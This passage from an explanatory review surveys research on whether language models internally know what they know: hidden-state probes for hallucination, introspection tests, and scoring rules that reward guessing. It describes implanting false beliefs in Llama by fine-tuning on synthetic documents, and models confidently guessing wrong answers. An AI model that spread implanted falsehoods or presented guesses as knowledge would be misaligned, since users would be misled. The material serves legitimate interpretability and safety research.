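This evidence is only partly independent of the labelling. Attention carries the subject's hidden state to the end of the prompt, so if blocking attention to the subject changes an answer, corrupting the subject's hidden state probably will too. The lengths of the hidden states and the popularity figures are better evidence because neither was used directly in the labelling.

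The labelling matters less for the detection results. Choosing errors that depend strongly on the subject works as a control because it removes most of the difference in recall between the two groups. If hidden states also contained a strong, separate signal of truth, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each group should still have found it.

A more serious limit is that the probes appear to have used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written its answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer tokens. Gekhman and colleagues also gave their probe the complete answer and compared different answers to the same question, whereas Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions. The hidden state before the answer might not show that "Chicago" is about to be wrong, yet a probe given both answers might still rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago". So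 the studies don't contradict each other. A useful next experiment would probe associated errors at the answer tokens.

Cheang and colleagues also used models that were small by current standards and prompts that called for a short completion. They didn't test models that reason before answering, or methods that ask a model how confident it is. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes detected unsupported names and dates well in longer answers from Llama 3.3 70B, but they didn't report associated errors separately, so the probes' score could come mostly from errors without a strong association.

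### Falsehoods learned in training

The hardest case is a falsehood that the training text often states outright, because the model may store and recall it exactly as it would a fact.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created such cases on purpose. For each false claim, they had a model write news articles, textbooks and other documents as if the claim were true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

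The models used most of these claims as they would use facts. The model trained on a false baking temperature applied it when asked to write code for a smart oven. The models agreed with the claims only slightly less when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Letting Qwen3-32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on the hidden states for ordinary true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to the implanted claim and to the fact it had replaced. For most topics, the probe usually labelled the falsehood true and the fact false. This reversal was much less common for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

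Merely putting a false claim in the model's instructions often had the same effect on the probe, but models given a claim this way often dropped it when challenged. The probe's output can therefore reflect what the prompt currently supports, even when the model does not maintain the claim under challenge.

Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other topics for which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true claims from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each topic. The true implanted claims were a control to prevent the probe from succeeding just by recognising facts from synthetic documents.

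| Type of false claim | Example | Result of the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Missed all |
| Recent event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Generally caught |
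| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Generally caught |

The pattern suggests that the signal depends on how well a claim fits the rest of what the model has learned. An inverse cube law conflicts with much of physics, and even the model trained on it could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Nothing in the training text contradicted the claim about Indonesia, so the model had no basis for storing it differently from a true report. This fit is useful evidence that a claim is true, but a plausible invented claim can also fit perfectly.

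Even where the stricter probe worked, it may have detected something other than disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of that style. It also needed labels showing which implanted claims were false, and a model has no such labels when it answers a question.

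Fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about one claim differs from training on trillions of words in which a rumour appears only occasionally. Popular falsehoods on the web usually appear alongside corrections, as the claim that Obama was born in Kenya did, so models may represent them differently from settled facts. The experiment shows what can happen when a falsehood is plausible, frequent and rarely contradicted.

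### Whether an internal signal could certify truth

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives a general reason why no internal signal can guarantee that an answer is true. The paper defines truth by an external source that assigns each question its correct answer. A model computes its hidden states from its weights and the prompt, without access to that source. The 2026 revision concludes that "no internal quantity can determine factual unsupportedness in the worst case".

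A model's internal signals cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one if the training text would be the same either way. For example, two worlds could contain exactly the same text even though Obama was born in Honolulu in one and elsewhere in the other, where every record of his birthplace is forged. Training in the same way on that text would produce the same model in both worlds, with the same hidden states for the same question. Any probe of those states would therefore give the same answer in both worlds and be wrong in one of them, however large the model.

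The argument is sound, but it isn't what the paper's impossibility theorems prove. The main theorem treats parts of the model, such as attention heads, as bidders in an auction, each with its own private knowledge. It requires four things of the way they produce an answer:

- reporting its knowledge honestly is each part's best move, whatever the others do;
- the credits and charges that the parts receive for their influence add up to zero;
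- every part with relevant knowledge gains from taking part, or at least loses nothing;
- the answer is the best one that the reported knowledge allows.

According to the theorem, these properties can't all hold when the parts contest the same knowledge. In the paper's simplest model, contesting the same knowledge means that all the parts share some relevant fact. The theorem also assumes that no single available answer can express the whole relevant truth. The conflict can disappear if honest reporting only has to be best on average. Karpowicz calls this setting idealised and doesn't claim that every transformer or every question meets its conditions.

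Another of the theorems concerns confidence. Suppose several parts predict the next token with probability distributions $\pi^{(h)}$, and the model averages them with weights $\beta_h$ to get $\Pi$. For the token $y$ that actually comes next, the theorem measures

$$\Gamma = \sum_h \beta_h \big(-\ln \pi^{(h)}_{y}\big) - \big(-\ln \Pi_{y}\big).$$

If two equally weighted parts assign "Honolulu" probabilities of 90% and 30%, their average is 60%. The average of their penalties is 0.65 and the penalty of the average is 0.51, so $\Gamma$ is about 0.14. $\Gamma$ is positive whenever the parts assign that token different probabilities. Karpowicz interprets it as extra confidence from combining the predictions.

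$\Gamma$ doesn't indicate whether an answer is false. The same figures for "Chicago" would also give 0.14. A third theorem gives a similar gap for ordinary transformers, which add up scores instead of averaging probabilities. In the paper's worked example, the gap is positive even though a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox". Treating two parts as one changes the size of the gap without changing the model's output.

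The argument against a perfect truth signal is that whether a claim is true depends on facts outside the model. A signal that isn't guaranteed to be right could still be right most of the time, and Karpowicz agrees that internal signals can be predictive on average. How well they predict truth depends on how closely the training text follows the facts. If 98% of the claims that training text strongly supports in some field are true, a signal that perfectly detected such support would be misleading about only 2% of them. It would do worse on subjects with popular misconceptions, or where people have deliberately spread plausible falsehoods.

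Outside evidence helps, but checking an answer against documents tests whether they support it, not whether it is true. Karpowicz proves that a program can check whether an answer follows from a set of trusted documents, provided the answer makes finitely many claims and the program can decide what the documents imply. The correct answer that Canberra is Australia's capital would fail this check if the documents covered only the country's population and largest cities. An answer that repeats a document's false claim that water boils at 100 °C at every altitude would pass, though water boils at about 70 °C at the top of Everest.

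The two-worlds argument doesn't rule out a reliable signal of recall. Whether a model has stored an answer about Obama's birthplace and can retrieve it depends only on its weights and the prompt. Both are the same in the two worlds, so the correct verdict on whether the model can recall the answer is also the same.

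## Whether the signal is the model's own

Privileged knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that its hidden states hold and that another model reading the same question cannot supply. For example, a probe might correctly predict that a model will get the sprinter Pietro Mennea's birthplace wrong. The probe may have detected that this particular model can't recall the fact. But it may have detected only that the question is obscure, which another model could judge just as well, or that the model gives its answer a low probability, which anyone with access to the output can read.

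### P(True) and P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the best-known early tests of whether models can judge their own knowledge. They measured two probabilities, using models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "(A)" when it is shown a question and its own answer and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It became much more useful when the prompt included 20 examples and, for short answers, several of the model's other attempts at the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then right far more often than the model's answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

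P(True) is a judgement about the world, even when the answer is the model's own. A model that knows who the third US president was can reject "James Monroe" whoever suggested it. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

P(IK), short for "I know", is a prediction about the model itself, made before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues collected 30 answers to each question and used the share of right ones as the target, so 20 right answers out of 30 gave a target of 0.67. They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict this number from the question alone. The target isn't a perfect measure of knowledge, because a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100.

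The table gives AUROC scores for how well P(IK) separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model usually got right from those it didn't. The researchers trained one version only on trivia and another on the first four kinds of question, but neither on the math word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
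| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia did well on arithmetic but only somewhat better than chance on story completion and word problems. Its calibration carried over less well than its ranking, and on new kinds of question it mostly gave probabilities that were too low.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The score thus reflects whether the model can answer using the prompt, not only what its weights contain.

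### Judging how hard a question is

Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general. To check, they trained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on different text. The two models got mostly the same trivia questions right, so the researchers looked at the 650 questions that only model A answered correctly and the 826 that only model B did.

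Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only Model B got right. Model B's averages were 47.7% on its own set and 40.9% on A's. If P(IK) had measured only how difficult the questions were in general, both models would have had higher averages on the same set. Each model's average was instead higher on its own set, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points.

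The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model A was no better than model B at predicting A's results (both had an AUROC of 0.863). Model B was a little better than A at predicting B's (0.872 against 0.846).

Later work with larger models found even less sign that models have an advantage in predicting their own results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. When the models saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

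These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, and always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well as either model. But Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and without any fine-tuning. When the models were also given the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly.

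Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which answers eight different models had got right and wrong. For each of the eight, it predicted correctness better than a copy trained only on that model's record, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. They conclude that predicting correctness is a general skill that a model learns from past results and that doesn't depend on introspection. But the predictor read the full answers, so it may have succeeded partly by spotting mistakes in them, which is weak evidence about whether a model can tell what it knows before answering.

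### The disagreement test

The lack of an advantage could have another cause, which Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, set out to test. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. To test Llama, for example, they:

1. recorded which questions Llama answered correctly;
2. trained a probe to predict this from Llama's own hidden states at the end of the question;
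3. trained another probe to predict the same thing, Llama's correctness, from Gemma's or Qwen's hidden states for the same question;
4. compared the two probes on new questions.

Across all the questions, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over other models' states in predicting whether it would answer correctly. For example, the probe on Qwen's own states predicted Qwen's correctness on the trivia questions with an AUROC of about 0.74, and the best probe on another model's states had about 0.75.

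But any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. If Gemma's hidden states contained a perfect signal of whether Gemma would succeed and nothing about Llama, that signal would still predict Llama's results correctly about 80% of the time. Because Gemma's private information about itself can also predict Llama's results, an equal score doesn't show that Llama has no private information.

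To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested their already trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The probe on the model's own states now did better on facts in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it had no advantage on mathematics.

They put the advantage for facts at about 5%. This isn't a difference in accuracy or in AUROC. It is the share of the possible improvement that the model's own states provide:

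$$\frac{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}}{1 - A_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states. If $A_{\text{other}}$ is 0.50 and $A_{\text{own}}$ is 0.53, using the model's own states adds 0.03 of a possible 0.50, or 6%.

Those numbers are close to the real ones. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3 32B as a rival source of predictions, the three original models' advantage on facts, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC and was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations. For Gemma on trivia, the reported figures imply that its own states scored about 0.53 and the best rival's about 0.50, which is chance. The advantage was larger at the best layer, 0.030 to 0.081, but even there the figures imply that no model's own states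 scored above 0.6.

Low scores are expected, because the models tend to be unsure about the questions on which they differ. Still, a probe with a score of 0.53 is hardly better than chance at predicting which of these questions the model will get right.

The test also puts the rival probe at a disadvantage. If that probe has learned to predict Llama's success from Gemma's own, it will be wrong on every question where the two differ. Part of the gap may therefore come from these errors rather than from Llama's states being very informative. The result is good evidence that a model's hidden states contain some information specific to that model, but it doesn't show that this information helps much on ordinary questions, where other models' states predicted the results about equally well.

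The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense. Models trained on different text will remember different obscure facts, and Gemma can't infer from a question about Mennea how often he appeared in Llama's training data. Much of a mathematics problem's difficulty is visible in the problem itself, so any capable model can assess it.

The advantage for facts was also absent in the first layers, became reliable around layers 10 to 15, and grew after that. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

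Most of what the probes detected may still be familiarity with the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues gave the models only the names and nouns from each question, probes on the resulting states kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. The probes also read the hidden state before the model had written anything, and a model's private advantage might be larger at the answer, where Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best.

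### Repeating the output's confidence

A probe that only tracks a model's confidence in its output can still give a signal specific to that model. Gemma can't predict from a question alone what probability Llama will assign to its own answer. But such a probe reveals nothing that isn't already in the output probabilities.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal is confidence of this kind. The probes predicted the pretraining penalty at each token of Wikipedia text. This penalty is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael ranked the tokens by the probe's score, by the penalty and by the probability of the model's top choice. Carmichael then removed from the first two rankings whatever the third ranking and the hidden state's length could predict, and correlated what was left.

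The controls lowered the correlation between probe and penalty from 0.51 to 0.29 in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Across 14 models from six families, they removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation, ranging from 44% to 76%. In GPT-2, also controlling for output entropy lowered the correlation further, to 0.21.

A large overlap was almost inevitable with this target. If a model gives its top choice a probability of 90% and is well calibrated, the penalty will usually be small, so confidence predicts the penalty by design. The penalty is also high when several continuations would be fine, as in "Sweden has beautiful lakes", so a probe that predicts it isn't necessarily detecting ignorance. The 60% figure may therefore not apply to probes that detect wrong answers to factual questions. The comparison is still worth making for those probes, because Orgad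 and colleagues' probes sometimes did little better than the model's token scores.

The signal that remains after the controls varies a lot between models. In the Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the remaining correlation was only about 0.10, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 in the other Pythia models. The 1-billion-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have the same width, both had a readable signal early in training. The smaller model still had it at the end, but the larger one lost it while its predictions kept improving. A probing method that works on one model may therefore fail on its successor, even a more capable one.

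### A misplaced threshold

A model can also have the right information in its output and still give the wrong answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 models a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" for all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were valid, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

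This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it was in the output. Before softmax, the model has a score for "yes" and a score for "no", and the difference between them, $m = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$, determines the answer. If these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The probabilities of "yes" are then 98% and 88%, so the model says "yes" both times, even though it ranks the two conclusions correctly. Raising the threshold on $m$ from 0 to 3 would make both answers right.

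The real model behaved much like this. Its average $m$ was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, but ranking by $m$ gave an AUROC of 0.89. Choosing a better threshold on arguments structured differently from those in the test raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because they moved the average $m$ close to zero. The probe added little in larger models, as the table shows.

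| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when limited to "yes" or "no" | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| AUROC of the output difference $m$ | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Advantage of the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from testing models of at most 8 billion parameters on artificial logic and maze problems. In particular, a misplaced threshold can't explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, because the measure Gekhman and colleagues used compares rankings of answers, which don't change when a threshold moves.

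A probe's advantage may also depend on how well the model can do the task. On short maze problems, which the smallest model could only partly solve, the probe scored 0.70 and the output difference 0.59, a wider gap than in any of the logic tests. Recalling an obscure fact may be more like solving these mazes than like solving a logic problem the model has already mastered.

Villuri and colleagues also found that a probe can look better than it is when wrong answers are easy to recognise from the text alone. When the models had to write conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the features scored 0.95 under strict grading, compared with 0.82 for the hidden state. The models often failed by writing fragments.

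### Introspection about knowledge

Even if a signal is specific to a model and not visible in its output, the model may not be examining its own recall. A person asked whether they know where Mennea was born can try to remember the place, or can say yes because the name sounds familiar. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites 1997 work by Asher Koriat, which found that people's apparent ability to monitor their memory often comes from cues such as familiarity and not from direct access to the memory.

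Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to work similarly. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the circuit for deciding whether the model knows a name appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about it. A model can therefore answer questions about its knowledge without inspecting its own activity. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer about a paper by Andrej Karpathy.

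Lindsey proposes four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective:

- the report is accurate;
- it depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report;
- the influence is internal, and doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output;
- the model represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just turn the state directly into words.

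When a model says "I know this" because a name is familiar, it can be right, since models usually have stored facts about familiar names. But the statement fails the causal condition as a report about recall, because it would stay the same if recall failed. It might still meet that condition as a report about familiarity. Lindsey tested for introspection by adding concepts to the hidden states of several Claude models and asking whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey didn't directly demonstrate the fourth condition.

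A model can also notice a state without knowing what is in it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters reported an added concept in 54% of its coherent replies but named the right one in only 14%. About three-quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". A model might similarly detect that recall has gone badly without being able to tell whether it never stored the fact or stored it but can't retrieve it.

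Singh and colleagues argue that many tests of introspection don't even establish privileged access. In one such test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence against a fact they had stored, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the stored answer, Paris, was represented across the layers. The models then saw examples labelled with one of three levels of strength and had to predict the level for new cases. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

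Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input embeddings of the subject and the false answer, here "France" and "Rome". It was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The models could have based their predictions on something as simple as how common the names are, without using their later hidden states.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model uses its hidden states to label a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection. Detecting whether a fact is available could be the same kind of ordinary processing. To introspect in the strong sense, a model would need a second process that examines its process of recall.

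A model's answer to "Do you know this?" would be useful if it reliably matched what the model could recall, however the model reached that answer. But the mechanism matters because an answer based on familiarity will be wrong in predictable cases, such as obscure facts about famous people.

Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle the question. They suggest looking for cases where the ability to answer is separate from the ability to judge one's answers, as it is in people. Two people can be equally accurate but differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and disturbing parts of the prefrontal cortex can impair confidence judgements without affecting performance. The equivalent in a model would be an intervention that worsens its reports about its knowledge but leaves its answers unchanged.

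The interventions on familiarity features don't meet this standard. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 also interfered with recall. Activating the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku made it invent an answer about an unknown person, so those features evidently didn't reflect whether the model had recalled anything.

A more direct test would use a famous person whose birthplace the model can recall. Researchers could block that recall while leaving the features for a familiar name active, then ask the model whether it knows where the person was born. If it still answered yes, its report would come from familiarity. If it answered no, the report would depend on recall. In that case, researchers could look for a part of the network that they can disable to make such reports unreliable while the model still gives the right birthplace.

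## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model could have an accurate internal signal of what it can recall and still answer every question. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guesses to the pretraining objective and to how people score models afterwards. Both would encourage a model to guess even if it could tell that it was guessing.

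### Producing an answer and judging one

A web page that mentions Brenda Johnston's birthday would normally give a date. A model that predicts such text well therefore gives most of its probability to dates, even if its training data never mentioned her. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 possible dates, and the model has no information about which is right, so it will almost always give a wrong one.

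Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. In the judging task, half the answers come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can do this task. It counts as judging an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers. If every question has $V$ valid answers and $E$ wrong ones, then

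$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of answers it misjudges. $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it judges valid and the total the training text gives to those answers.

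Suppose the model has no information about Brenda Johnston's birthday. Its best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it judges every date to be wrong. This is correct for all the wrong dates but incorrect for the true one whenever it comes up, so $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.5. The valid answers are the true date and "I don't know", so $V/E$ is 2/364. $\delta$ is zero because the model judges no answer valid. The formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

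A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, although it misjudges the true date just as often. If the training text always states a date, this model predicts the text badly, because it gives all its probability to an answer that never appears there. That makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and puts the lower limit below zero, so the limit no longer implies that the model makes any errors.

Pretraining pushes models toward a kind of calibration that makes some wrong guesses hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues measure departures from this calibration with $\delta$, and show that it is the rate at which the training penalty changes when all the answers judged valid become more or less probable by the same factor. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in these probabilities would lower the penalty, so training tends to make that change. Post-training has other aims and can move a model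 away from this calibration, so hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished assistant. For example, a program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

The bound also does not rule out an internal signal of ignorance. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), consider the bound consistent with research that detects hallucinations from a model's internal states. They think even an ideal model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text.

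### Facts that appear once in training

How often a pretrained model must guess depends on how many people are like Brenda Johnston. Nobody can count the birthdays that a text leaves out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often they would come up. If 20 of the last 100 birds you saw were the only ones of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species you haven't seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of someone's birthday, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave.

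Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training statements and $s$ is the share that are the only mention of a fact. Suppose there are 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are the only mention. Then $s$ is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only 1 million statements and the same $s$, the third term grows to 0.12 and the guaranteed error rate falls to about 8%.

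In this argument, the errors come from birthdays that never appear in the training text. A model may remember a birthday that appears once, and the number of such birthdays matters only as a way to estimate how many others are missing.

The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so no pattern helps a model guess a missing one. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people come up in questions as often as they do in the training text. Birthdays fit the first assumption well, but birthplaces fit it less well, because a model could guess from Pietro Mennea's name that he was born in Italy even if it had never seen the name before.

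The bound also explains little about some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that a paper's title usually appears in several places, such as the authors' CVs and publication indexes, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The bound also doesn't cover recall failures, which were far more common than missing facts when Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on facts from Wikipedia.

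Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted link. They first used very simple models that choose each item in a sequence based on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose, as predicted, from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was smaller than the bound would require of a calibrated model, but calibration also got worse as the share rose, and the bound is lower for less calibrated models. These models can also create a false record by joining parts of two true ones, so not every error reflects a missing fact.

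Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucinations by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%.

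These hallucination rates come from text in which the model chose whom to write about. A model that has seen some biographies many times will probably write about those people more often. That wouldn't help a user who asks about somebody else. The T5 model's accuracy on prompts about particular people stayed roughly the same.

### What the scoring rewards

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

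Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that abstains when unsure scores 70, and the one that guesses scores 76 on average. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 70, but the second would average 4.

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question state how confident a model should be before it answers. If that threshold is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

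$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the expected score for three answers. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Required confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | 20% chance of being right | 60% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.20 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

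(The paper gives the cost at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Stating the threshold matters because users differ. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess, while a doctor checking a dose would not. If tests don't state the penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses less would do better on some and one that guesses more would do better on others. Stating the penalty could let one model do best on all of them by adjusting when it guesses.

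Ackermann and Emanuilov were replying to this argument when they claimed that transformers have no internal representation of what they know. If the scoring causes the guessing, changing it should make models abstain more often when they don't know the answer, whereas if models have no such representation, a penalty for wrong answers could only make them abstain more often on every kind of question. Results from the probes described earlier support the first explanation for unfamiliar names and unsuccessful recall. No scoring rule would help much when a model recalls a false answer as readily as a true one, because the model would have little basis for treating that answer as a guess.

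Tests that reward only correct answers can encourage guessing only indirectly, since a test score doesn't change a model's weights. But developers also use the same rule in training. According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a common way to train reasoning models rewards only correct answers. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a confident correct answer, and abstaining gets the same reward as an error.

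### Expressions of doubt before post-training

Without post-training, nothing in particular leads a model to express doubt when it lacks a fact. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* tested this with a 318-million-parameter model trained on classical Chinese, with no post-training. The researchers wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event. In one of the mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and presents the art of flying.

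The mixed prompts had the highest perplexity, 4.24 times that of the real events, compared with 2.39 times for the invented ones. Part of this may reflect the absurdity of the prompts rather than historical knowledge, because flying would be an odd subject in any classical text.

The model used expressions of doubt in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.5% to unfamiliar ones. Officials in the classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before they answer in detail, and the model had learned the phrase as a courtesy. The researchers call the difference between the two rates only suggestive, because it comes from seven versions of the model saved during a single training run.

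Similar tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models used 30 prompts of each kind. Invented events had 1.70 to 2.51 times the perplexity of real ones in the English models and 1.57 times in the largest Japanese model. In the two smaller Japanese models, invented events had lower perplexity than real ones, but the difference was not significant. In all, six of the eight models tested separated real from invented history.

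None of the eight models tested expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. The English models expressed doubt in roughly 4% of answers to both kinds of question, and the Japanese models, trained largely on encyclopedia articles, in less than 1%. GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

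The evidence on doubt is more limited than the evidence on perplexity. It comes from 30 questions for the English models and 10 for the Japanese ones, with 30 answers to each, and the researchers measured doubt only by counting set phrases. The questions were also separate from the historical prompts, so the study doesn't show that a model answered confidently on the same prompts where it had high perplexity. But it shows that pretraining can produce an internal difference without matching expressions of doubt, at least in models of up to 1.56 billion parameters.

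### Teaching a model to use the signal

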